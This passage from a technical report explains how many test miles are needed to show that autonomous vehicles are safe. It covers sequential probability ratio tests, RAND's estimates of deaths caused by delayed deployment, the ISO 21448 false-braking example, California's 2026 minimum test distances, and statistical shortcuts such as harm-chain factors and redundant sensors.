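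Each further extension raises the risk. Suppose a developer counts deaths, checks after every mile whether the record so far would pass at 95% confidence, and stops at the first success. A vehicle as deadly as human drivers has about a 17% chance of passing within 1.78 billion miles. If the driving never ends, the vehicle is certain to pass eventually.

Betschinske and colleagues call this practice optional stopping, and note that testers may do it without intending to deceive. Each extension of the test gives a bad vehicle another chance to pass by luck. The same problem arises when a company publishes its fleet's results every few months and readers wait for the first statistically significant result.

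Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian methods avoid the problem. The posterior probability that a vehicle is unacceptable depends only on the prior and the data, so it means the same thing no matter when the tester stops. But to limit how often a vehicle with exactly the unacceptable rate passes, a planner still has to account for every look at the data.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that allows for a decision at any point. It compares how well the two rates, λ₁ and λ₀, explain the record so far. After t miles with x failures, the Poisson formula gives a probability of that record under each rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

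L = (λ₁/λ₀)^x × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)t)

L starts at 1. Every mile without a failure lowers it slightly, and every failure multiplies it by λ₁/λ₀. A low value favours the acceptable rate and a high value favours the unacceptable one. The rule is:

- The vehicle passes as soon as L falls to CR/(1 − PR).
- It fails as soon as L reaches (1 − CR)/PR.
- Otherwise the test continues.

The passing boundary follows from the definition of L. Suppose the vehicle passes when L reaches 1/16. Every record that ends in a pass is then 1/16 as likely under the unacceptable rate as under the acceptable one, so the total probability of passing is also 1/16 as large. That probability is CR at the unacceptable rate and 1 − PR at the acceptable rate, so CR = (1 − PR)/16. The same argument for records that end in a fail gives the failing boundary.

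Taking logarithms turns the rule into distances. With x failures so far, the vehicle passes once

t ≥ [ln((1 − PR)/CR) + x ln(λ₁/λ₀)] / (λ₁ − λ₀)

and fails if failure number x comes at or before

t = [x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − ln((1 − CR)/PR)] / (λ₁ − λ₀)

The limits for accepting and rejecting are two parallel straight lines on a plot of failures against distance, and the test continues while the record stays between them. *Consecutive Sequential Probability Ratio Tests of Multiple Statistical Hypotheses* (2012) uses the same kind of line in tests that choose among more than two ranges of the failure rate.

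Peskir and Shiryaev (2000), in *Sequential testing problems for Poisson processes*, prove that Wald's test is optimal for choosing between two Poisson rates. No other test with risks as low has a shorter average length at either rate. The result does not cover vehicles whose true rate lies between the two.

### An example with deaths

Suppose the unacceptable rate is the human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the acceptable rate is half that. The consumer's risk is 5% and the producer's risk is 20%. The vehicle then passes when L falls to 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, and fails when L reaches 0.95/0.20, or 4.75.

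With no deaths, the vehicle passes after ln(16)/(0.545 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 509 million miles. Each death doubles L, and offsetting that takes another 127 million miles. The vehicle therefore passes at 636 million miles with one death and 763 million with two.

The first two deaths cannot fail the vehicle, however early they happen. The vehicle fails if a third death occurs within the first 96 million miles, a fourth within 223 million or a fifth within 350 million. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need at least 23 years to pass.

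Wald's approximations also give the average length of the test. At the acceptable rate, ln(L) falls by an average of 0.167 per 100 million miles. It ends at −2.77 if the vehicle passes, which happens 80% of the time, and at 1.56 if it fails, so its average final value is −1.91. Dividing −1.91 by −0.167 gives an average test length of 1.14 billion miles. The same calculation at the unacceptable rate gives about 640 million miles. The fixed plan with the same two rates and nearly the same risks requires 1.78 billion miles.

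These figures are slightly too low. Wald's method assumes that L lands exactly on a boundary. This is true when the vehicle passes, because L falls smoothly between deaths, but a death can push L well past the failing boundary. *Sequential Decision Problems for Processes with Continuous time Parameter. Testing Hypotheses* (Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1953) derived the exact probability of each result for a Poisson process. The exact formulas were long too laborious for routine use, so *Sequential Tests for Exponential Populations and Poisson Processes* (Haggstrom, 1979) provided simpler approximations and tables. A computer can now evaluate the exact formulas immediately.

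| Deaths per 100 million miles | Chance of passing (exact) | Average length, Wald | Average length, exact | Average deaths in the test (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (unacceptable) | 5.3% | 640 million miles | 740 million miles | 8.1 |
| 0.79 (between the two) | 39% | 1.14 billion | 1.32 billion | 10.4 |
| 0.545 (acceptable) | 84% | 1.14 billion | 1.23 billion | 6.7 |
| 0.109 (a tenth of the human rate) | over 99.9% | 590 million | 590 million | 0.6 |

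The exact producer's risk is 16%, lower than planned, but the consumer's risk is slightly over its 5% limit. A planner who must keep the consumer's risk within 5% can require L to fall to 1/20 instead of 1/16, which raises the minimum distance needed to pass from 509 million miles to 550 million.

Part of the sequential test's saving over the fixed plan comes from stopping once the vehicle can no longer pass, which a tester can also do under the fixed plan. A vehicle fails the fixed plan at its 13th death, so stopping there doesn't affect either risk. With that change, a vehicle with the human death rate averages about 1.2 billion miles and 12.9 deaths before the fixed test ends. The sequential test reduces these averages further, to 740 million miles and 8.1 deaths.

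The disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance how long the test will last. A test of a vehicle with the acceptable rate has a 19% chance of still running at 1.78 billion miles, when the fixed plan would have given an answer. The planner can set a maximum distance, but then has to recalculate the boundaries, because forcing a decision at that point changes both risks.

### A shorter average but not a shorter minimum

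Betschinske and colleagues, who assess ways to reduce test driving for driver-assistance and automated systems, see the main benefit of sequential tests as being able to stop early. A sequential test can also continue after an extra failure that would force a fixed test to start again, because its boundaries already allow for that failure.

Even the shortest possible pass in a test that can stop early usually takes more miles than a zero-failure test. In the example, it takes 509 million miles, compared with 275 million. Betschinske and colleagues find an exception only when the planner accepts a very high producer's risk. With a consumer's risk of 1%, the producer's risk would have to exceed about 92%, so most good vehicles would fail.

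Even that exception comes from Wald's approximation. If a test passes any vehicle that covers t miles without a failure, a vehicle with the unacceptable failure rate λ₁ will pass with probability at least e^(−λ₁t). This probability exceeds the stated consumer's risk, CR, whenever t is less than −ln(CR)/λ₁, the distance the zero-failure test requires. No sequential rule can therefore pass a vehicle sooner than the zero-failure test without exceeding that risk.

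The guarantee also depends on where the planner sets the acceptable and unacceptable rates. To limit the chance that a vehicle worse than required will pass, both must be at or below the required rate. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a 2024 proposal for driver-assistance features that uses the required rate as the acceptable one and sets the unacceptable rate higher. The proposed test therefore distinguishes a system that barely meets the requirement from one that is worse.

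In the example, this mistake would make the human death rate the acceptable rate and twice the human rate the unacceptable one. The vehicle could pass after only 254 million miles without a death. A vehicle as deadly as human drivers would pass 84% of the time, and one that was 44% deadlier would pass 39% of the time. The nominal consumer's risk of 5% would apply only to vehicles at least twice as deadly as human drivers.

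### Choosing the risks by their costs

The 5% and 20% in these plans are conventions. A planner can instead start from the cost of each error and work out the pass mark. Suppose the two rates are equally likely before the test. Once the driving is over, the expected cost is lower if the vehicle passes whenever

L × (cost of passing an unacceptable vehicle) < cost of failing an acceptable one

In the fixed plan of 1.78 billion miles, L is 0.25 after 12 deaths and 0.49 after 13. Allowing up to 12 deaths therefore minimises the expected cost only if passing the unacceptable vehicle is between two and four times as costly as failing the acceptable one. For someone who considers it ten times as costly, the best limit over the same distance is ten deaths.

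*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) applies decision theory to the earlier choice of how much a developer should test. Its policies are "closed-loop" because the recommended amount of testing depends on the results so far.

In this model, the developer decides every quarter how many tests to run, each over the same distance. The developer's belief about the rate of hazardous events is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which act roughly as counts of events and tests. After n more tests with k events, the parameters become α + k and β + n. The developer has made the safety case once the rate has at least a set probability, such as 95%, of being at or below a reference rate.

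Making the case for safety earns a reward of η, a number between 0 and 1, and each hazardous event carries a penalty of 1 − η. If η is 0.95, making the case is worth as much as avoiding 19 hazardous events. Dynamic programming gives the best policy by starting with the last quarter, computing the best number of tests for every possible record, and using those values to work back through the earlier quarters.

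In one example, the reference rate is one event per test and the prior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, so α is 2.5 and β is 5. The probability that the vehicle meets the reference rate is already 92%. One test without an event would raise it to over 96% and complete the safety case. The chance of no event is 63%, so with η at 0.95 the expected benefit of the test is 0.63 × 19, or 12 events, compared with the half an event expected during the test. If the test instead produces one event, the probability drops to 90%, and the developer needs two more tests without an event.

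Morton and colleagues find that a developer should test most when the observed rate is low but the record is still short. A developer with a bad record should usually stop, though continuing can make sense if the record is short, many quarters remain, improvements are likely, or other evidence suggests the vehicle is safer than it looks. In one set of policies, developers who discounted future rewards by half each quarter ran 3.2 tests at a time on average. Those who valued future rewards as highly as immediate ones ran 2.2, but were willing to test after a wider range of records.

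Regulators can use the model to judge how evidence from simulation or earlier vehicles affects the length of a road test. Evidence that suggests a rate well below the reference can shorten the test. Evidence that suggests a rate only slightly below the reference can lengthen the test if that evidence is uncertain, and evidence of a rate above the reference always lengthens it.

A result published by Morton and colleagues needs correcting. They calculate how much the proof must be worth before a developer with an observed rate above the reference should make a single, final attempt. They get 350 events at 90% confidence, 1,800 at 95% and 25,200 at 99%, and conclude that no realistic developer would try. But their formula for the number of future events treats the unknown rate as varying at random from one test to the next, although the model assumes it is constant. This makes it seem almost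 impossible that a vehicle with a poor early record was merely unlucky.

The figure of 1,800 comes from a record of five events in four tests. If the event rate is constant, the attempt is worthwhile for that record if proof of safety is worth about 180 events. The advice to stop is still sound when the events are deaths, but a developer could easily value proof of safety at more than 180 disengagements.

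Morton and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out the cost of the driving. The model rewards the developer for demonstrating safety whether or not the vehicle is safe, and it does not count harm to the public after an unsafe vehicle passes. The policy therefore suits a developer trying to meet a standard, but a regulator still has to decide how strict the standard should be.

### The deaths from waiting

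Strict standards lead to more deaths if they delay vehicles that are safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the 2016 mileage report, and David Groves estimated this effect for RAND in 2017. They compared a policy that allows autonomous vehicles on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates annual road deaths with and without autonomous vehicles. The user must supply the growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars, the speed of adoption, the effect of automation on how much people drive, and the safety of autonomous vehicles at first and over time.

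RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives the results for 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of them, and more in the long term in all of them. Two scenarios show the size of the effect:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
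| Vehicles become about 90% safer | by 2035 | before going on sale |
| Autonomous share of miles reaches 80% | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Nearly all of the difference of 520,000 lives comes from later years, when autonomous vehicles are much safer and far more common. The initial 10% advantage contributes very little. If autonomous vehicles drove 1% of American miles, or about 33 billion a year, a 10% improvement would prevent about 36 of the roughly 360 deaths that human drivers would cause over the same distance.

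The argument therefore depends on whether early sales speed up improvement and adoption. Kalra and Groves assume that vehicles learn mainly by driving, so a large fleet in customers' hands improves faster than a small test fleet. According to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), large improvements before deployment would probably be slow and difficult. If developers could make the same progress with small fleets and simulation, the main harm from waiting would be slower adoption, and a short wait would do much less harm. The two scenarios leave out a middle course, driverless taxi services, which collect miles on public roads without a general release.

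A 10% rule is also hard to apply. With the usual risks of 5% and 20%, a mileage test would take about 55 billion miles to show that a vehicle with 10% fewer deaths is better than human drivers. Even a vehicle with no deaths would have to drive 305 million miles to show a rate at least 10% below the human one. It would need 1.1 billion miles to show a rate 75% below and 2.7 billion to show one 90% below, so the stricter policies would also delay good vehicles by requiring longer tests. Kalra acknowledges in RAND's account that there is no accepted way to tell when a vehicle has reached a given level of safety.

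RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's project. It states that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

### Which error is worse?

If only expected deaths count, the usual preference for a low consumer's risk is hard to justify in RAND's setting, where the unacceptable rate is the human rate. Passing a vehicle with exactly that rate and letting it replace human drivers doesn't change the number of deaths, but failing one with half that rate leads to an average of 0.545 more deaths for every 100 million miles that people keep driving themselves. Passing a vehicle raises the death toll only if it is deadlier than human drivers, and the deadlier it is, the less likely it is to pass. A vehicle that is 50% deadlier has about a one in a thousand chance of passing the sequential test above.

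This assumes that the test measures how safe the vehicle will be in service. If the test roads are easier than those in service, or an update introduces a new fault, a vehicle that passed can be much deadlier than human drivers, and the whole fleet can have the same problem at once. A low consumer's risk gives some margin against such errors but does not correct them.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or half asleep. A careful, sober driver has a lower risk than average, so switching to a vehicle only 10% better than average could put them in more danger, even while total deaths fell.

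Another objection is that early autonomous vehicles could kill some people who would otherwise have lived, while the lives saved later would mostly be other people's. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars have not agreed to this risk, and many would never ride in an autonomous vehicle. Anyone who thinks it wrong to impose a risk of death on one person to benefit another will not accept fewer total deaths as a sufficient answer. But human driving also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them, and delay leaves those risks in place. The objection is therefore strongest against vehicles that are worse than human drivers for some group, such as pedestrians, and much weaker against vehicles that lower the risk for everyone on the road.

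Early deaths could also slow adoption. Groves suggests that society may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from people, and Kalra warns that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. Barkenbus (2018) argues that pressing a technical solution on a sceptical public can set the technology back indefinitely, citing nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

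In RAND's two scenarios, early introduction saves 1.1 million lives by 2070 and late introduction saves 580,000. Suppose that late introduction is certain to save that many, but early introduction could provoke a backlash so severe that autonomous vehicles save nobody by 2070. Early introduction still saves more lives on average if the chance of such a backlash is below 47%. That chance could be higher if the backlash only delayed the vehicles by a few years, because fewer lives would be lost. Treating the late figure as certain favors waiting, because nearly perfect vehicles would also kill people and could provoke a backlash.

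There are also ways to reduce road deaths besides automating early or late. *Selling AI*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that promoters' constant appeal to safety has crowded out discussion of them. RAND's model does let users assume that ordinary cars become safer over time. The safer they become, the fewer deaths autonomous vehicles can prevent, and the less harm a delay does.

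Kalra and Groves conclude that admitting vehicles only just better than the average driver may be too permissive, given what people expect of machines, and that "a middle ground" may save the most lives. For a test plan, that would mean setting the unacceptable rate somewhat below the human rate and keeping the producer's risk low enough that a clearly safer vehicle is likely to pass.

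## Distances set by standards and regulators

Kalra and Groves do not specify who should set the unacceptable rate. Standards bodies and regulators could set it, but few of their documents contain a driving distance. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driver-assistance and automated driving systems, includes an example that derives a distance from accident statistics. California sets minimum test distances but does not tie them to a failure rate. The European Union suggests a tolerable death rate but no distance, and most other authorities specify neither.

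### ISO 21448: braking without cause

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The example in its Annex C is an automatic emergency braking system that brakes without cause, so that the car behind may run into it. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, the calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. This gives the human benchmark, the average distance between rear-end collisions. To be strict, the analyst uses the highest estimate of the distance and the lowest estimate of the collisions.
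2. Divide the human rate by a safety factor of at least 1 to get the unacceptable rate. A second factor adjusts for human collisions that followed justified braking.
3. Choose a confidence level and use the zero-failure formula to find how far the system must drive without braking falsely.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one rear-end collision per million miles. With a safety factor of 1 and 95% confidence, the system must drive 3.0 million miles without a false braking. A safety factor of 2 doubles the distance to 6.0 million miles.

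The comparison is strict because the test counts every false braking, including the many that cause no collision. It is also lenient, because it treats all rear-end collisions as preventable, and no braking system can prevent them all. Betschinske and colleagues, who interpret the benchmark as a rule that the system must not cause more rear-end collisions than it could prevent, suggest a further factor to allow for this.

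The manufacturer repeats the calculation for every hazardous behaviour it identifies. The same miles can count towards the tests for several behaviours, but a good system has to pass every test. A good system with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

### A confidence level of about two-thirds

The example in the standard uses 67% confidence, according to Betschinske and colleagues, and the standard sets no minimum. A system with exactly the unacceptable failure rate, λ₁, would therefore pass a third of the time. They add that raising the confidence to 99% would multiply the distance by 4.6, but the formula gives 1.11/λ₁ at 67% and 4.61/λ₁ at 99%, a ratio of 4.2. A ratio of 4.6 would fit a starting confidence of 63%, where the required distance equals the average distance between failures at the unacceptable rate. The consumer's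 risk is 33% at 67% confidence and 37% at 63% confidence, both far above the usual range.

A large safety factor can make up for low confidence, so the confidence level alone does not show how strict a test is. In a zero-failure test, a system that only matches the human benchmark passes with a probability equal to the consumer's risk raised to the power of the safety factor. At 67% confidence, that probability is 33% with the minimum factor of 1, 11% (0.33²) with a factor of 2, and 5% with a factor of 2.7. The last case requires the same distance as 95% confidence without a safety factor.

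Higher confidence also makes good systems more likely to fail. In the illustration with a safety factor of 1, a system that brakes falsely once every 10 million miles fails the test 10% of the time at 67% confidence and 37% of the time at 99%.

Betschinske and colleagues trace the standard's formula to a paper by Littlewood and Wright, who derived it using Bayesian methods and a flat prior. After T miles without a failure, this prior gives a probability of 1 − e^(−λ₁T) that the failure rate is below λ₁. This probability equals the classical confidence level, so for an assessor who holds that prior, 67% confidence means a 67% probability that the system is good enough.

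The Jeffreys prior would shorten the distance for 95% from 3.00/λ₁ to 1.92/λ₁, but a system with the unacceptable rate would then pass 15% of the time instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues reject the shorter distance and recommend the flat prior until there is an agreed way to justify another. ISO 21448 lets manufacturers use expert knowledge of similar systems to reduce the test distance, but there is no standard method for turning that knowledge into a prior.

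### Vehicles that can hand back control

A conditionally automated vehicle drives itself but may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for the safety of automated driving, suggested that such vehicles need "a similar amount of real-world test driving" to current driver-assistance systems, which a driver must supervise at all times. The published specification may word this differently.

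The draft keeps the distance manageable by taking it from existing practice instead of from a tolerable risk, but this is hard to justify statistically. A driver can correct most of an assistance system's mistakes, so the test can concentrate on the few that happen too suddenly to correct, such as false braking. A conditionally automated vehicle has to deal with everything on the road until the person takes over, so its test should also count the serious crashes that it fails to avoid. If the test counts deaths, the zero-failure distance at RAND's benchmark is 275 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues likewise conclude that the method used for driver assistance would give an infeasible distance at higher levels of automation.

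### California's minimum distances

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, and some of them took effect that day. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a procedure in which a company first tests its vehicles with a driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a commercial service.

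California DMV's testing rules (*Order to Adopt*, Article 3.7) require 50,000 miles with a test driver before a company may test a light vehicle without one. The distance is 500,000 miles for goods vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more, and 10,000 miles for vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour. The deployment rules (*Order to Adopt*, Article 3.8) require the same distance again without a driver before the vehicle enters commercial service. A light vehicle that needs a person in the driver's seat skips the driverless stage, so its total is 50,000 miles.

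A driverless light vehicle therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles in total, and a heavy one needs a million. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that 200,000 of the million must be driven in California. The 50,000-mile figure already appeared in the proposed deployment rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8 Express Terms* (2025).

The regulations do not specify how many failures are allowed. Instead, the company must report its crashes, hard braking and certain system failures from the previous year, and describe its safety case. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more information. It may refuse the permit if it finds that the vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", which the regulations do not define.

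The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single standard covers all of automated driving, so each company has to state which standards and methods it used. The DMV's earlier *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes the safety case as a way to review applications more thoroughly while still letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

California's requirement sets a distance but no limit on failures, so any vehicle can complete it, and the decision then depends on the DMV's judgement. Nobody can calculate the consumer's or producer's risk without knowing how the DMV would respond to each possible test record.

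### What 50,000 miles can show

The next table shows the conclusions a record without failures would support. The third column applies to any kind of failure, and the last two use RAND's benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Requirement | Miles | Rate ruled out at 95% confidence if there are no failures | Chance of no reported crash at the human rate | Chance of no reported crash at ten times the human rate |
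|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle, one stage | 10,000 | one per 3,300 miles | 98% | 83% |
| Light vehicle, one stage | 50,000 | one per 16,700 | 91% | 39% |
| Light vehicle, both stages | 100,000 | one per 33,400 | 83% | 15% |
| Heavy vehicle, one stage | 500,000 | one per 167,000 | 39% | under 0.1% |
| Heavy vehicle, both stages | 1 million | one per 334,000 | 15% | under 0.1% |

The 50,000-mile stage is about 3% of the 1.6 million miles needed to show parity with human drivers on reported crashes. Even a vehicle that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have a 39% chance of completing it without a reported crash. The million miles for heavy vehicles are closer to the 1.6 million, but RAND's benchmark covers all motor vehicles, and trucks may need a different one.

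These distances provide almost no evidence about a vehicle's fatality rate. A light vehicle a thousand times as deadly as the average American vehicle would have a 58% chance of driving 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

The crash figures also assume that nobody intervenes, so they apply directly only to the driverless stage.

Fifty thousand miles can give a rough estimate of the rate of more frequent events. Waymo's vehicles averaged one disengagement every 12,100 miles from 2017 to 2019. At that rate, a vehicle would average about four in 50,000 miles. If it had four, the 95% interval for its rate would run from one per 46,000 miles to one per 4,900. That is precise enough to distinguish a vehicle that needs help every few hundred miles from one that seldom does.

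The estimate becomes much weaker when the company divides the miles among conditions. The company must test throughout its operating domain, but the rules for light vehicles do not set a minimum number of miles for each condition. If a tenth of the 50,000 miles are in heavy rain, driving those 5,000 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above one per 1,700 miles.

### System failures replace disengagements

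The new regulations also end the disengagement reports that Zheng and colleagues used to plan their tests. Companies must now file monthly reports of each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. This requirement began in late August 2026, 120 days after the regulations took effect.

The DMV explains that the old reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Manufacturers had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety. The new count leaves out many harmless events, which should make it a better measure of faults. Companies must report a system failure even if a simulation predicts no crash.

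But the company now has to decide whether each takeover was a response to a malfunction. This may be difficult for the hazards that ISO 21448 addresses, where the system works as built but misinterprets the scene. If a driver takes over because the vehicle has wrongly predicted a cyclist's path, one company might call this a system failure and another a precaution. Their rates would then be hard to compare with each other, and neither could be compared with the old disengagement rates.

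The rules for hard braking are less open to interpretation. On roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, companies must report any braking that is harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). The report must identify what the system was braking for, and one possible answer is "no recognized object". Together with the monthly mileage that companies must report, these answers could provide the false-braking rate that the ISO example needs, at least for faster roads. Companies must also report each time a driverless test vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.

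### Approval without a required distance

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles comes closest to a numerical safety target. As adopted in 2022, it gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. A manufacturer may use other measures if it shows that they leave no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

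A zero-failure test of that criterion at 95% confidence would take 3.00/10⁻⁷, or 30 million hours, which is 34 years for RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars. The regulation does not require such a test. Approval depends on an assessment of the manufacturer's safety analysis and safety management, together with simulation, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in service.

The criterion is set per hour, so the equivalent rate per mile depends on speed. At 25 miles per hour, it is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of RAND's American benchmark, and the zero-failure distance is 750 million miles. At a motorway speed of 60 miles per hour, the rate is 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles and the distance is 1.8 billion miles. An hourly limit therefore requires a lower death rate per mile from faster vehicles, even though motorways are usually the safest roads per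 mile.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets no distance either. It requires the system to cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Approval authorities examine the manufacturer's design and safety processes and test the vehicle on the track and on the road. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in service.

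The United States has no federal approval stage for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which do not set a test mileage for the automated system. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. California's new regulations require companies to send the same crash reports to the DMV.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an authorisation scheme, which the government plans to implement fully in the second half of 2027. The scheme's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the Act does not set a required test distance.

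That standard is more demanding than RAND's benchmark, the average driver, but it is harder to turn into a test. Accident statistics do not separate careful and competent drivers from the rest, so a planner would have to estimate their failure rate. If careful and competent drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, the zero-failure distance would double to 550 million miles.

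### Should regulators set a minimum?

A fixed minimum is easy to check and applies equally to every company. It also gives frequent faults a chance to appear while a trained driver can still intervene. A problem that occurs on average once every 16,700 miles has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles. Simulation can't offer quite the same assurance, because its designers may have left out the situation that causes the problem.

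The driverless stage is another check before commercial service begins. A light vehicle with ten times the human rate of reported crashes would have a 61% chance of at least one such crash in 50,000 driverless miles, which would give the DMV a warning. At twice the human rate, the chance is only 17%. The 50,000-mile minimum is therefore more useful for finding very bad vehicles than for comparing a reasonably good one with human drivers.

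The main danger is that the public or the regulator will treat a completed distance as proof of safety. A single minimum also does not vary with the difficulty of the operating domain. A light vehicle that uses a few quiet suburban streets must complete the same 50,000 miles as one that covers a large city and its freeways.

Another weakness is that the rules for changing a driverless testing permit don't require more test miles for new driving software. A company must drive a further 25,000 miles in a light vehicle, or 250,000 in a heavy one, before it can apply for any of seven changes, such as a new area, a new type of road or different operating hours, which would include adding Sunday service. Software updates are not on the list, even though they can alter the vehicle's failure rate everywhere it drives. The earlier calculations by Zhao and colleagues show that an old version's record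 may provide little evidence about a new one. Inside Global Tech warns that companies planning any of the seven listed changes may have to allow extra time for the permit process.

A longer minimum would provide better evidence but favour companies with large fleets. Ten vehicles each driving 210 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in 24 days. They would take about two years to drive the 1.6 million miles needed to show parity on reported crashes, and over 350 years to drive the 275 million miles needed to show parity on deaths.

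California could make the existing test distance more informative by adding a limit on system failures. If the DMV allowed up to five failures in 50,000 miles, a vehicle that averaged one failure every 4,760 miles would pass only 5% of the time, and a vehicle that failed a tenth as often would almost always pass. But a formal limit would give companies a reason to classify doubtful cases as precautions. As with disengagements, it would also give drivers a reason to wait longer before intervening, which could make the test more dangerous.

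## Reducing the real miles: simulated crashes and more frequent events

At a fixed consumer's risk, the zero-failure distance depends only on the unacceptable rate, so the test is shorter when the event it counts is more frequent. A tester can count something more common than a crash, or simulate traffic in which crashes are more common than on real roads. Either way, the tester then has to convert the result into a crash rate for real driving, which requires assumptions that a plain mileage test does not need.

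### From hazardous events to harm

The ISO driving distance treats every false braking as a failure, although few of them hurt anyone. ISO 21448 also allows a less strict calculation, which Betschinske and colleagues set out. A hazardous event leads to harm only if the circumstances make harm possible (exposure), nobody manages to prevent it (controllability), and the outcome is bad enough to count (severity). The rate of harm is therefore

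rate of hazardous events × P(exposure) × P(not controlled, given exposure) × P(harm, given not controlled)

If f is the product of the three probabilities and λ₁ is the unacceptable rate of harm, the unacceptable rate of hazardous events is λ₁/f. The zero-failure distance becomes

T = −ln(CR) × f / λ₁

Suppose the unacceptable rate is again one injury crash per million miles. Suppose also that another car is close behind in one in ten false brakings, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in ten of those cases, and that one in ten of those collisions injures somebody. One false braking in 1,000 then causes an injury crash, so one injury crash per million miles corresponds to one false braking per 1,000 miles. At a consumer's risk of 5%, the required distance falls from 3 million miles to 3,000.

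The fraction provides the link between events and harm that the disengagement plans lacked, but any error in it carries over into the claim. If one false braking in 500 causes an injury crash, a vehicle at the supposed limit has two injury crashes per million miles instead of one. A vehicle with exactly the unacceptable injury rate then brakes falsely only once every 2,000 miles, so it passes the test 22% of the time instead of 5%. Extra miles would give a more precise rate of false braking but would not correct the fraction.

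Using the vehicle's own record to estimate the fraction of false brakings that cause injury would take as many miles as estimating the injury rate directly. To estimate a fraction of 1 in 1,000 to within 20%, the tester needs about 96 injury crashes, which would take 96,000 false brakings. Studying the three steps separately would give the same precision with about 2,600 trials of each, or 7,800 in total. To study controllability, the tester could have volunteers in a driving simulator follow a car that brakes for no reason.

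Betschinske and colleagues consider this method ready to apply, but repeat several warnings from Putze and others. The formula assumes that the steps form a simple chain and that only one kind of hazardous event leads to the harm. If several kinds do, the analyst must add their contributions. The probabilities can also depend on the vehicle, because a continuously driving system influences the situations it gets into.

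The same reasoning also applies one step earlier, to whatever triggers the hazardous event. An emergency braking system brakes falsely only after it has wrongly predicted a collision. Suppose the limit is one false braking per 100,000 miles, which takes 300,000 miles to test directly, and wrong predictions occur once every 100 miles. The developer must then show that at most one wrong prediction in 1,000 leads to braking. At 97.5% confidence, which allows for error in the rate of wrong predictions, this takes about 3,700 wrong predictions with no false braking.

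Collecting those with the new vehicle would take 370,000 miles, more than the direct test requires. The method saves driving only if the developer replays recordings from earlier vehicles through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the developer must then show that old and new recordings produce the same distribution of wrong predictions.

### Testing redundant sensors separately

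Many autonomous vehicles use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If a vehicle overlooks an object only when every sensing channel does, and the channels fail independently, the vehicle's probability of overlooking an object is the product of the channels' probabilities. A vehicle with two equally reliable channels then overlooks no more than one object in 100 million if each channel overlooks no more than one in 10,000. Testers need far less data to demonstrate the rate for each channel than the rate for the whole vehicle.

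Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate how many labelled images are needed to test a vehicle's perception for German roads. In their most favourable case, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion images, which would cost over a trillion euros. Two independent channels reduce the number of images to 52 million, and three reduce it to 1.5 million.

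The saving shrinks quickly if the channels tend to fail together. For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ,

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the saving to about a hundredfold. With a correlation of 0.6, the two-channel vehicle would overlook about 6,000 objects in 100 million instead of one.

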